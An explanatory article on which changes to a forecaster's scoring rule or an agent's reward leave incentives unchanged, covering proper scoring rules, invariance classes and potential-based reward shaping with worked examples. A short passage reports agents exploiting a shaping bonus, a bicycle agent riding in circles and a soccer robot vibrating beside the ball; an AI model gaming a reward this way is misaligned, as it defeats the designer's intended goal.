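# Changes to a Reward or Score That Leave a Learner's Incentives the Same

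## What does it mean for a change to leave incentives the same?

A scoring rule is a formula for paying forecasters. It takes a probability forecast and the outcome, and returns a number. Similarly, a reward function assigns a number to each move made by an agent that acts step by step, and the agent tries to collect as much as it can over time. Statisticians and meteorologists have studied scoring rules since the 1950s. Reward functions belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error.

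In both fields, some changes to the score or reward do not affect what the forecaster or agent should do. A weather forecaster who gets an extra £2 whenever it rains, whatever the forecast, has no new reason to forecast rain. Anyone who wants to infer a reward from behaviour, or to compare two rewards, has to know which differences leave incentives the same. That requires an exact definition of "the same incentives", and there are several to choose from.

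### A forecaster and an agent

For the forecaster, the *outcome* x is 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it does not. The *report* r is the probability of rain that the forecaster states, say 0.7. The scoring rule S(r, x) gives the payment for each report and outcome. A convenient rule is S(r, x) = 1 − (r − x)², a version of the quadratic rule that Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. With this rule, a report of 0.7 earns 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it does not. The *expected score* is the average payment, weighted by the forecaster's own belief about the outcome. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 from reporting 0.7.

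Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the score as a reward that the forecaster wants to maximise, and call a rule *proper* if the honest report does at least as well as any other. Other writers treat the score as a penalty to minimise, which reverses the sign but leaves the mathematics the same.

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of an agent acting in a sequence of states. In a small example, a delivery robot has a battery that is either charged or flat. When charged, it can drive fast, which earns 10 and leaves the battery flat half the time, or drive slowly, which earns 6 and keeps it charged. When flat, it can only recharge, which earns 0. A reward one step later counts half as much (the discount factor γ is 0.5), and the robot runs for ever. The terms below follow *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial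 Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023).

| Term | Meaning | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| State, s | The agent's current situation | Charged |
| Action, a | What the agent does there | Drive fast |
| Transition probabilities | The chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s | After driving fast: ½ charged, ½ flat |
| Policy, π | A rule that gives the probability of each action in each state | Always drive fast when charged |
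| Return | The sum of rewards along a course of events, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ | Rewards of 10, 0 and 10 contribute 10 + 0 + 2.5 = 12.5 |
| Value, V(s) | The expected return from state s under the policy | 16 when charged, 8 when flat |
| Q-value, Q(s, a) | The expected return from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards | Slow once, then fast: 6 + 0.5 × 16 = 14 |
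| Advantage, A(s, a) | Q(s, a) − V(s): how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average in that state | Driving slowly: 14 − 16 = −2 |
| Optimal policy | A policy with the highest expected return | Always drive fast when charged |

The values under the fast policy come from two equations, one for each state: V(charged) = 10 + 0.5 × (½V(charged) + ½V(flat)) and V(flat) = 0 + 0.5 × V(charged). The only solution is V(charged) = 16 and V(flat) = 8. The fast policy is optimal because no action has a positive advantage over it.

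### What drops out of the comparison

If a term adds the same expected amount to each of the learner's options, it doesn't change how they compare, because U(a) + k is larger than U(b) + k exactly when U(a) is larger than U(b). The amount can vary from day to day, as long as the learner can't affect its expected size.

In this table, the forecaster again believes there is a 70% chance of rain and chooses among three reports. The third column adds 2 to the score if it rains. The fourth column adds the reported number to the score.

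| Report | Expected score | With 2 extra if it rains | With the report added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.15 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | **0.79** | **2.19** | 1.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 2.10 | **1.70** |

The rain bonus has an expected value of 1.4 whatever the forecaster says, so the differences between scores are the same in the third column as in the second. The other bonus depends on what the forecaster says, and it makes falsely claiming certainty the best choice.

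The robot's options are whole policies. If every reward goes up by 1, including the reward for recharging, the values rise from 16 and 8 to 18 and 10. The Q-value of driving slowly rises from 14 to 16, so its advantage stays at −2. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) gives the general result that adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises every value by c and leaves all advantages unchanged. This holds here because the robot runs forever. If one of its actions could end the run, the robot would control how many extra 1s it collected, and the bonus would no longer cancel out when policies are compared.

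Some less obvious reward terms also leave incentives the same. One example is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of states. A proof in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that this changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, which is the negative of the average of Φ over starting states. That average is the same for every policy because the agent does not choose where it starts.

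For agents, the principle also holds in reverse, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove in *Calculus on MDPs*. Suppose that adding a term F leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the original reward was. Then it does so when the original reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under a zero reward, so every policy must still be optimal when F is the only reward. All policies therefore earn the same expected return, C, from F. Adding F to any other reward adds C to every policy's expected return, which preserves the whole ranking of policies, not just which ones are optimal. The same proposition gives a state-by-state test. Under F alone, all the actions available in a reachable state must have the same optimal Q-value.

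The condition "whatever the original reward was" rules out changes that preserve the best choice only by luck. For example, a bonus of 0.1 for reporting exactly 0.7 leaves the best report in the table unchanged, but only because that report was already 0.7. If a forecaster who believes in a 60% chance of rain is offered the same bonus, the best report moves from 0.6 to 0.7, which has an expected score of 0.85, against 0.76 for honesty.

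### Five things that a change might preserve

So far, "the same incentives" has meant roughly that the learner makes the same choice. The literature uses the phrase for at least five different properties, and a change can preserve one without preserving another.

The least demanding requirement is that the **best option** stays best. If three routes are worth 3, 2 and 1, a change that makes them worth 3, 1 and 2 passes. A learner that always finds the best route will still choose the same one. Real learning algorithms often find something less than the best, so the order of the other two routes matters too. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the **ranking of all options**. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this requirement is strictly stronger, because two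 rewards that rank all policies alike have the same optimal policies, but two rewards can have the same optimal policies and still rank the rest differently. This is consistent with the result of Jenner and colleagues, which concerns a single added term that has to be safe for every reward at once.

Scoring rules show the same gap. Under both the quadratic rule and the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Yet Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that different proper rules rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. If the chance of rain is 70%, the quadratic rule gives a report of 1.0 a better expected score than a report of 0.3. The logarithmic rule reverses that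 ranking because a report of 1.0 would score minus infinity on a dry day.

Whether a change preserves a ranking also depends on what is being ranked. Replacing sure payoffs of 0, 4 and 9 with their square roots, 0, 2 and 3, keeps their order but can change the ranking of gambles. A coin toss between 9 and 0 has an expected payoff of 4.5, which is better than a sure 4. After the change, the toss has an expected payoff of 1.5, which is worse than the sure payoff of 2. A rescaling that only keeps the order preserves *ordinal* information, while choices between gambles depend on *cardinal* information, the relative sizes of the gaps between payoffs. If gambles are ranked by expected payoff, only multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant preserve the ranking of all gambles.

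When chance affects outcomes, an agent's actions are gambles over possible futures. Skalse and colleagues conclude that error-free comparisons between courses of events, which reveal only their order, are in general not enough to find an optimal policy. Even without chance, a change that preserves the order of individual rewards can alter which option is better. With a discount factor close to 1, a reward of 9 now beats 4 now and 4 on the next step. Taking the square root of each reward reverses this preference, because the first option is then worth 3 and the second almost 4.

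A third thing to preserve is the **behaviour of a noisily rational learner**, which picks better actions more often but does not always pick the best one. The usual formula gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where A is the advantage under the optimal policy and β sets how sharply the learner favours good actions. Researchers use it as a rough model of people, who make more mistakes when little is at stake. With β = 1, the robot drives slowly about 12% of the time. Doubling all its rewards leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but moves the advantage of driving slowly from −2 to −4, and the robot then drives slowly less than 2% of the time. Halving β would undo the change, so an observer who does not know β cannot tell whether the robot has more at stake or chooses more carefully.

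*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) identifies, in two propositions, exactly which reward changes preserve the ranking of policies and which preserve the noisily rational policy. The changes that preserve the ranking are potential shaping, positive scaling, and S′-redistribution (moving reward between the possible next states of an action while its expected reward stays fixed). The same changes, except scaling, preserve the noisily rational policy. Any change that preserves noisily rational behaviour therefore also preserves the ranking, and with it the best option.

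The last two concern learners still in training, which adjust their policy a little after each batch of sampled rewards. A change might preserve the **expected training update**, which is the average adjustment over all the samples the learner could have drawn, or the **whole course of learning**. Suppose a crude learner tries A or B with equal chance, then shifts its preference towards whichever it tried by an amount equal to the reward. With rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, the average shift is 0.5 towards A. With rewards of 101 and 100, the average shift is the same, but each step is now about 100 in one direction or the other, and the learner may take far longer to make progress.

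These two do not fit into the ordering of the first three. Some methods for training language models standardise the rewards within a group of responses to the same prompt by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and rewards of 2, 4 and 6 both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. *VeriGate* (2026) proves, for one such method, that adding any constant to all the rewards for a prompt, or multiplying them all by any positive constant, makes no difference to the update. Doubling the rewards therefore does not change this update, although it does change the behaviour of a noisily rational learner.

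### Invariance classes

What counts as "the same" depends on the purpose, so a useful definition has to name the purpose. Skalse and colleagues do this with a function f, which can be anything computed from a reward, such as the optimal policy, the ranking of policies, or a table of Q-values. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are in the same *invariance class* when f(R₁) = f(R₂). The function usually also depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so the classes can change when the environment does.

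Four reward functions for the robot show how the grouping shifts with the purpose. The last column again uses β = 1.

| Rewards for fast, slow, recharge | Optimal value when charged | Optimal action when charged | Noisily rational robot drives slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 10, 6, 0 | 16 | Fast | 12% |
| 1 added to each: 11, 7, 1 | 18 | Fast | 12% |
| Doubled: 20, 12, 0 | 32 | Fast | 2% |
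| Cube roots: 2.15, 1.82, 0 | 3.63 | Slow | 53% |

If f is the optimal policy, the first three rewards are in the same class. If f is the noisily rational policy, only the first two are. If f is the optimal value, each reward is in its own class. The cube roots keep the three reward values in the same order, but they are in a different class for every purpose in the table. This is because driving fast has an uncertain effect on the battery, so the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order.

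The theory of scoring rules has two matching definitions. Waghmare and Ziegel call two rules equivalent if one equals a positive multiple of the other plus a function of the outcome alone. They describe this change as "inconsequential" for a forecaster choosing the best report. If the multiple is 1, the rules are *strongly* equivalent, and the difference in expected score between any two reports is the same under both.

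The definition by Skalse and colleagues is useful because it covers two problems at once. Let f describe a source of data, such as the observed behaviour of an agent whose true reward is R\*. Even with unlimited data, a method that fits the data perfectly is only guaranteed to find some reward R with f(R) = f(R\*). The invariance class is then exactly the ambiguity that more data of that kind cannot remove. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives a typical case. Noisily rational choices depend only on differences between the values of the actions in a state, so any change that shifts all of those values by the same amount does not affect the behaviour.

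Now let g describe an application, such as computing an optimal policy. Any reward R with g(R) = g(R\*) works as well as R\*, so differences between rewards in the same class don't matter for the application. The data are good enough for the application if f(R) = f(R\*) guarantees g(R) = g(R\*), that is, if each class of the data source fits inside a single class of the application.

Someone who watches the robot drive slowly 12% of the time, and knows that β is 1, can work out that driving slowly is worse by 2. They can't work out the value of either action, but they don't need to in order to choose the better one. Watching a robot that always drives fast shows only that fast is better, not by how much, so it isn't enough to predict how often a noisily rational robot with the same reward would drive slowly. Processing the data further can't help, because any computation on f(R\*) gives the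 same result for every reward in the class.

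## Why can a scoring rule be shifted by any function of the outcome?

A forecaster chooses among reports. If the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and reports r, the expected score is p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0), written S̄(r, p). A rule is proper if S̄(p, p) is at least as large as S̄(r, p) for every p and r. It is *strictly proper* if the honest report is always the only best one.

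The quadratic (Brier) rule is strictly proper. Its expected score for a report r and belief p is S̄(r, p) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)², and only the last term depends on the report. The zero-one rule, which gives a score of 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens, is proper but not strictly proper. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a score of 0.7 from any report above 0.5, so an honest 0.7 does no better than a careless 0.9. Gneiting and Raftery also warn about a rule that looks sensible but is not proper, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. With a belief of 0.7, the expected score is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r, so the best report is 1.

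Now multiply a proper rule by a positive number a and add any amount h(x) that depends only on the outcome. The new expected score is

p·[a·S(r, 1) + h(1)] + (1 − p)·[a·S(r, 0) + h(0)] = a·S̄(r, p) + [p·h(1) + (1 − p)·h(0)].

The last bracket does not contain r, and a is positive, so the report that maximises S̄(r, p) also maximises the new score. This holds for every belief, as long as the forecaster cannot influence the weather and cares only about the expected payment.

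Take the quadratic rule with a = 1, a belief of 0.7, and a large outcome-only term: h(1) = 5 and h(0) = −2.

| Report | Payment if it rains | Payment if it is dry | Expected payment | Loss compared with honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.75 | −1.25 | 3.65 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 5.91 | −1.49 | **3.69** | 0 |
| 1.0 | 6.00 | −2.00 | 3.60 | 0.09 |

The extra term gives the forecaster a strong reason to hope for rain, but no reason to change the forecast. It adds 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−2) = 2.9 to every row, so the losses in the last column do not change.

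The proof also works when the options are not probabilities. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2006) states the result for any decision with a loss that depends on an action and an outcome. For example, a farmer who gets a subsidy after every frost should still cover the crops on the same nights as before.

Other transformations of a score can change which report is best. Squaring the quadratic rule's scores keeps them in the same order, since they all lie between 0 and 1. But for a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7, reporting 0.7 then has an expected score of 0.66, while reporting 1 has 0.70. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, prove that a continuous function applied to the score is guaranteed to preserve properness only if it is a straight line with a positive slope. Adding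 a function of the outcome allows more freedom, because the shift can be different for each outcome.

### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

Let G(p) = S̄(p, p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief p. For a yes-or-no event, G contains all the information needed to rebuild the scoring rule, at least where G is smooth:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)·G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − r·G′(r),

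where G′ is the slope of G. The McCarthy–Savage theorem says that a rule is proper exactly when it has this form for some convex G, meaning a curve that never bends downwards. If G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper. Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, credits the statement to John McCarthy, who published it in 1956, and the proof to Hendrickson and Buehler in 1971. McCarthy is better known for designing the programming language Lisp, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. Leonard Savage's version also dates from 1971.

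A graph of G over the possible beliefs, from 0 to 1, illustrates the theorem. The forecaster chooses the tangent to the curve at r by reporting r. The tangent's height at 1 is the score if it rains, its height at 0 is the score if it stays dry, and its height at p is the expected score for someone with belief p.

For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p). At p = 0.7, G is 0.79 and its slope is 0.4, so the tangent there reaches 0.79 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.91 at p = 1 and 0.79 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.51 at p = 0. These are the two payments for a report of 0.7.

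A convex curve never goes below its tangents, so the highest tangent at p is the one that touches the curve there, which is the tangent for the honest report. Conversely, every proper scoring rule has a convex G. Under any scoring rule, the expected score for a given report is a straight-line function of the belief. If the rule is proper, G is the upper edge of these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex.

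Where G has a corner, several lines touch it, and the rule has to specify one of them. In the theorem, Gneiting and Raftery allow a score of minus infinity when a forecaster declares an event impossible and it happens. The logarithmic rule needs this exception. Its curve is G(p) = p·log p + (1 − p)·log(1 − p), the negative of Shannon entropy.

The vertical gap at p between the curve and the tangent for report r is the expected loss from reporting r instead of p. This is the *divergence*,

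d(p, r) = G(p) − G(r) − (p − r)·G′(r).

The expected score a forecaster loses by reporting r when they believe p is (p − r)² under the quadratic rule. Under the logarithmic rule, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

Adding a term h that depends only on the outcome changes G(p) to G(p) + p·h(1) + (1 − p)·h(0). The added part is a straight line in p. For example, it is 7p − 2 when h(1) = 5 and h(0) = −2. At every p, it adds the same amount to the curve and to each of its tangents, so the gaps between the curve and its tangents stay the same. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, state that for outcomes of any kind, two rules that differ only by a function of the outcome have identical divergences. Dawid's formulas show that multiplying the score by a constant a multiplies the divergence by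 a.

For smooth rules, the converse also holds, so only outcome-only terms leave the expected score lost by every possible misreport the same. If two curves G₁ and G₂ give the same divergence, their difference D satisfies D(p) = D(r) + (p − r)·D′(r) for every p and r, so D is a straight line. Any straight line on the interval from 0 to 1 has the form p·h(1) + (1 − p)·h(0), which is the expected value of a term h that depends only on the outcome.

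Mark Schervish found another way to write proper rules, which Gneiting and Raftery also present. It considers many people who use the forecast, each of whom acts when the forecast is above their own threshold q. A person with threshold 0.3, for example, takes an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 30%. A wrong forecast hurts only the people whose thresholds lie between the forecast and the true probability, because everyone else makes the same choice. A proper rule adds up these losses, with a weight on each threshold. For smooth rules, the weight is G″(q), the curvature of G. The quadratic rule gives every threshold the same weight, while the logarithmic rule uses 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1.

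Besides the weights, Schervish's formula contains only two free numbers, S(1, 1) and S(0, 0), which are the scores for a fully confident forecast that turns out right. Changing these two numbers while keeping the weights fixed is the same as adding h(1) to the score when the outcome is 1 and h(0) when the outcome is 0.

### Rules that always agree about accuracy

Two scoring rules are equivalent if they differ only by a positive multiple and a term that depends only on the outcome. Equivalent rules always agree about which of two forecasters is more accurate, because the term adds the same amount to both forecasters' expected scores. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, prove the converse for smooth proper rules on yes-or-no events. If two such rules agree about every pair of reports, whatever the true probability, they are equivalent.

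The proof uses a *canonical form*, one standard representative for each group of equivalent rules. In canonical form, a certain forecast that turns out right scores 1, and the lowest expected score that an honest forecaster can have is 0. Any smooth, strictly proper rule can be put in this form as follows:

1. Subtract S(1, 1) from every payment for rain and S(0, 0) from every payment for a dry day. Confident and correct forecasts now score 0.
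2. Multiply by the positive number that makes the lowest honest expected score −1.
3. Add 1.

For the quadratic rule, the first step gives −(r − x)². An honest forecaster's expected score is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is −0.25, so the multiplier is 4 and the canonical form is 1 − 4(r − x)². The version that adds 5 for rain and subtracts 2 for dry weather has S(1, 1) = 6 and S(0, 0) = −1. Subtracting these also leaves −(r − x)², so the canonical form is the same. For the logarithmic rule, the same steps give 1 plus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

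Two rules with different canonical forms have different curves. Under either rule, two reports tie when the true probability is at the point where their tangents cross. Witkowski and colleagues show that there is always a pair of reports that, at some true probability, tie under one rule but not the other, so only one of the rules rates one forecaster as more accurate than the other.

Under every strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. These rules therefore form a single invariance class if the purpose is to find the best report for each belief. But they can rank two wrong forecasters differently, so if the purpose is to compare such forecasters, the class splits into many, one for each canonical form.

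The split matters in practice, especially for rare events. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 5%, and one forecaster says 0.5% while another says 11%.

| Rule | Expected loss from reporting 0.5% | Expected loss from reporting 11% | More accurate report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.0020 | 0.0036 | 0.5% |
| Logarithmic | 0.071 | 0.023 | 11% |

The quadratic rule favours the report closer to 5%. The logarithmic rule puts a weight of about 200 on a threshold of 0.5% and only 10 on a threshold of 11%, so it penalizes underestimating the chance of a rare flood much more heavily.

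Witkowski and colleagues give a similar example with the spherical rule, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²), where r is the reported probability. If the true probability is 0.7, a report of 0.51 has a higher expected score than a report of 0.9 under the quadratic rule, but a lower one under the spherical rule.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) concludes that when none of the competing forecasts is perfect, ranking them definitively requires another measure of quality. Waghmare and Ziegel recommend choosing the rule to suit the application, and using Schervish's weights may be one way to do this. For example, a town that would evacuate at a 2% chance of flooding needs a rule with plenty of weight near 2%.

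### Subtracting other forecasters' scores

The added term can be complicated, as long as it doesn't depend on the forecaster's report. Forbes, for example, subtracts the score that a fixed baseline forecast would have received. If it rains on 20% of days in a town, the baseline might be 0.2, and the new rule is S(r, x) − S(0.2, x). A forecaster who always repeats the baseline gets 0 every day. Because the baseline is fixed, its score depends only on the weather, so the new rule is equivalent to the old one.

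Kilgour and Gerchak went further in 2004 by replacing the baseline with the other forecasters. Under their *competitive scoring rule*, each forecaster gets their own score minus the average score of everyone else. Here is how it works for three forecasters under the quadratic rule:

| Report | Own score, rain | Competitive score, rain | Own score, dry | Competitive score, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
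| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.20 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.19 | −0.44 |

The competitive scores always add up to zero, so the forecasters can pay each other and the organiser needs no budget.

The amount subtracted now depends on other people's reports as well as the outcome, and those reports may carry information about the outcome. For instance, a forecaster might think that a rival has better data and is more likely to report 0.9 on days when it rains. This belief affects how much the forecaster expects to lose through the subtraction, but the expected loss is the same whatever the forecaster reports, because all reports arrive at the same time and the others cannot react to the forecaster's. Kilgour and Gerchak proved that honest reporting is optimal when each forecaster treats the other reports as fixed. Witkowski and colleagues extend the result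 to reports that are correlated with the outcome in any way.

Giving a prize to the forecaster with the highest score changes the incentives, even if the score is strictly proper. Witkowski and colleagues consider two forecasters, one who believes an event has a 0.8 chance of happening and one who believes the chance is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only when the event does not happen, which that forecaster expects 20% of the time. By reporting more than 0.9, the first forecaster would win whenever the event happens, or 80% of the time. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results, told the organisers that he had modelled the other competitors' submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

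Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition with a deterministic winner can always make honesty the only best choice. They propose a lottery instead. Each of the n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning, and the organiser adds 1/n times their competitive score, using a rule with scores between 0 and 1. The chance of winning is then itself a proper score. If it rains in the example above, the three chances are 27%, 35% and 39%. The lottery keeps forecasters honest, but it has the serious drawback that the best forecaster on the day is only slightly ahead. However, for two forecasters and one event, they prove that, under mild conditions, no honest competition that favours the more accurate forecaster can pick that person with higher probability than this lottery does.

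### Why dividing breaks honesty

The lottery needs chances that add up to 1. Dividing each forecaster's score by the total would achieve this, but Witkowski and colleagues show that it can distort forecasters' incentives. Suppose a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.5 faces a rival who always reports 1. On a dry day the rival scores 0, so the forecaster is certain to win with any positive score.

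| Report | Wins if it rains, dividing | Wins if it is dry, dividing | Overall, dividing | Overall, subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 100% | 71% | **62.5%** |
| 0.8 | 49% | 100% | **74%** | 58% |

With division, raising the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 improves the forecaster's chances if it rains and does no harm if it stays dry, whereas with subtraction the lower score on a dry day still counts in full.

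More generally, suppose that the organiser multiplies a strictly proper score by a positive factor w(x) that varies with the outcome. The forecaster then maximises p·w(1)·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·w(0)·S(r, 0). Up to a constant, this is the ordinary expected score of someone with a different belief,

p·w(1) / (p·w(1) + (1 − p)·w(0)),

and the best report is that altered belief. If the score counts double when it rains, a forecaster who believes in a 70% chance should report 1.4 / (1.4 + 0.3) ≈ 82%. A factor that is the same for both outcomes cancels out of the fraction, which is why a constant a is harmless.

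A factor that depends on other people's reports has the same effect if those reports are correlated with the outcome. Witkowski and colleagues describe a competition with four forecasters, in which the reports of two of them scale the scores of the other two. A forecaster who treats the other reports as fixed does best by reporting honestly. But all four have some information about the event, so their reports tend to be higher when it is going to happen. The best informed forecaster, whose belief is 0.8, expects an average factor of 0.6 if the event happens and 0.448 if it does not, and so does best by exaggerating and reporting 0.843.

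Meteorologists often divide scores in a similar way to adjust for some places having more predictable weather than others. A *skill score* is the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Subtracting the reference score in the numerator doesn't change the forecaster's incentives, but dividing by the denominator can, because it depends on the outcome.

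The distortion can be very large for a single forecast. With the quadratic rule and a reference forecast of 0.2, the denominator is 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it is dry, so errors on a dry day count 16 times as much. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain gets the highest expected skill score, 0.05, by reporting about 13%. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of −2.77. In practice, meteorologists calculate the numerator and the denominator over many forecasts before dividing. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting then becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, because each day's weather has less effect on the denominator.

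## Which changes to a reward leave the best policy the same?

Adding a bonus to a forecaster's score whenever it rains does not change the best forecast, because the forecaster cannot affect the weather. An agent's actions affect which states it reaches, so a bonus for reaching a state can change the agent's best policy.

Suppose an agent starts in state A and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In A, it can *stop*, which earns 1 and ends the run, or *go* to state B, which earns 0. In B, it can *finish*, which earns 2 and ends the run, or go *back* to A, which earns 0. Stopping immediately has a return of 1. Going to B and finishing has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the highest possible. Moving between A and B forever has a return of 0.

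Now suppose a designer adds a bonus of 5 for every arrival at B, to encourage the agent to try it. Going to B and then finishing is now worth 6.8. But an agent that never finishes collects the bonus on every second step, and its return is 5 + 0.81 × 5 + 0.81² × 5 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 26.3, so looping is now the best policy. Any bonus above about 0.42 has this effect.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on reward shaping, they explain that the agent earned extra reward for heading towards the goal and lost nothing for heading away from it. The agent learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Parr's (2024) lecture slides, *Shaping*, describe a similar failure in robot soccer. The designers added a reward for getting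 the ball, and the robot "vibrated" next to it, touching it repeatedly without trying to score.

### Potential shaping

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to add such hints without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent therefore gains extra reward when it enters a state with a high potential and loses reward when it leaves.

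The last column of this table uses Φ(B) = 5 and a potential of 0 for A and for the end of the run.

| | Original | Bonus of 5 for reaching B | Potential of 5 at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for *stop* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for *go* | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Reward for *back* | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Reward for *finish* | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Return from stopping at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Return from going and finishing | **1.8** | 6.8 | **1.8** |
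| Return from looping for ever | 0 | **26.3** | 0 |

With the potential, the agent still gets an early reward of 4.5 for moving to B, but it loses 5 when it leaves, whether it finishes or goes back. A loss of 5 one step later is discounted to 4.5, which exactly cancels the reward for arriving.

The same cancellation happens for any potential and any course of events s₀, s₁, s₂, and so on. The extra rewards, with their discounts, add up to

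[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and so does the first term as long as the potentials stay bounded. If the run ends, the first term is zero when the final state has a potential of zero. In both cases, the return changes by −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot affect because it doesn't choose where it starts.

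In the table, Φ(A) is 0, so the returns do not change. If the designer also sets Φ(A) = 3, the three returns fall from 1, 1.8 and 0 to −2, −1.2 and −3.

Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop add up to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that with discounting they may not. With Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 5 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent in B that goes to A and returns gets −5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = −0.95. But the loop also delays the penalty of 5 for eventually leaving B by two steps, which reduces its discounted size by 5 − 0.81 × 5 = 0.95. The two amounts cancel, so looping changes the agent's total discounted reward only through the original rewards.

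The return from each state s falls by Φ(s), so the value V(s) and every Q-value Q(s, a) in that state fall by Φ(s) too. The advantage is the difference between them, so it stays the same. Here are the figures for the optimal policy, using Φ(A) = 3 and Φ(B) = 5:

| State | Action | Original Q-value | Shaped Q-value | Advantage, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop | 1 | −2 | −0.8 |
| A | Go | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0 |
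| B | Finish | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| B | Back | 1.62 | −3.38 | −0.38 |

Skalse and colleagues list these shifts for every policy, optimal or not. A policy that has a return 0.1 below the best is still 0.1 below the best after shaping, so an agent that learns a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward has also learned a nearly optimal policy for the original reward.

A designer who already knew the optimal values could use them as the potential. With Φ(A) = 1.8 and Φ(B) = 2, the rewards for stop, go, finish and back become −0.8, 0, 0 and −0.38. These are the advantages, so the agent could find the best policy by looking only one step ahead. Klassen describes a more realistic case, in which an agent crosses a grid and each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of how many more steps the agent needs, and the potential is minus that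 estimate. A poor estimate can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best.

### Why no other term is always safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that a shaping term F(s, a, s′) changes the best policy in some environment if it cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ. More precisely, with the states, actions and discount factor fixed, each such F has transition probabilities and a reward R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R (as stated in *Robusta*, 2021).

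The result of Jenner and colleagues from the first section helps to explain why. In a given environment, a term that is safe for every reward must give all policies the same expected return. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, the agent might be able to choose between any two courses of events that start in the same state. A safe term therefore has to give both of them the same discounted total. Call this common total C(s). A move from s to s′ earns F(s, a, s′) straight away, and the total from s′ comes one step later, so

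C(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γC(s′).

Setting Φ(s) = −C(s) turns this into F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

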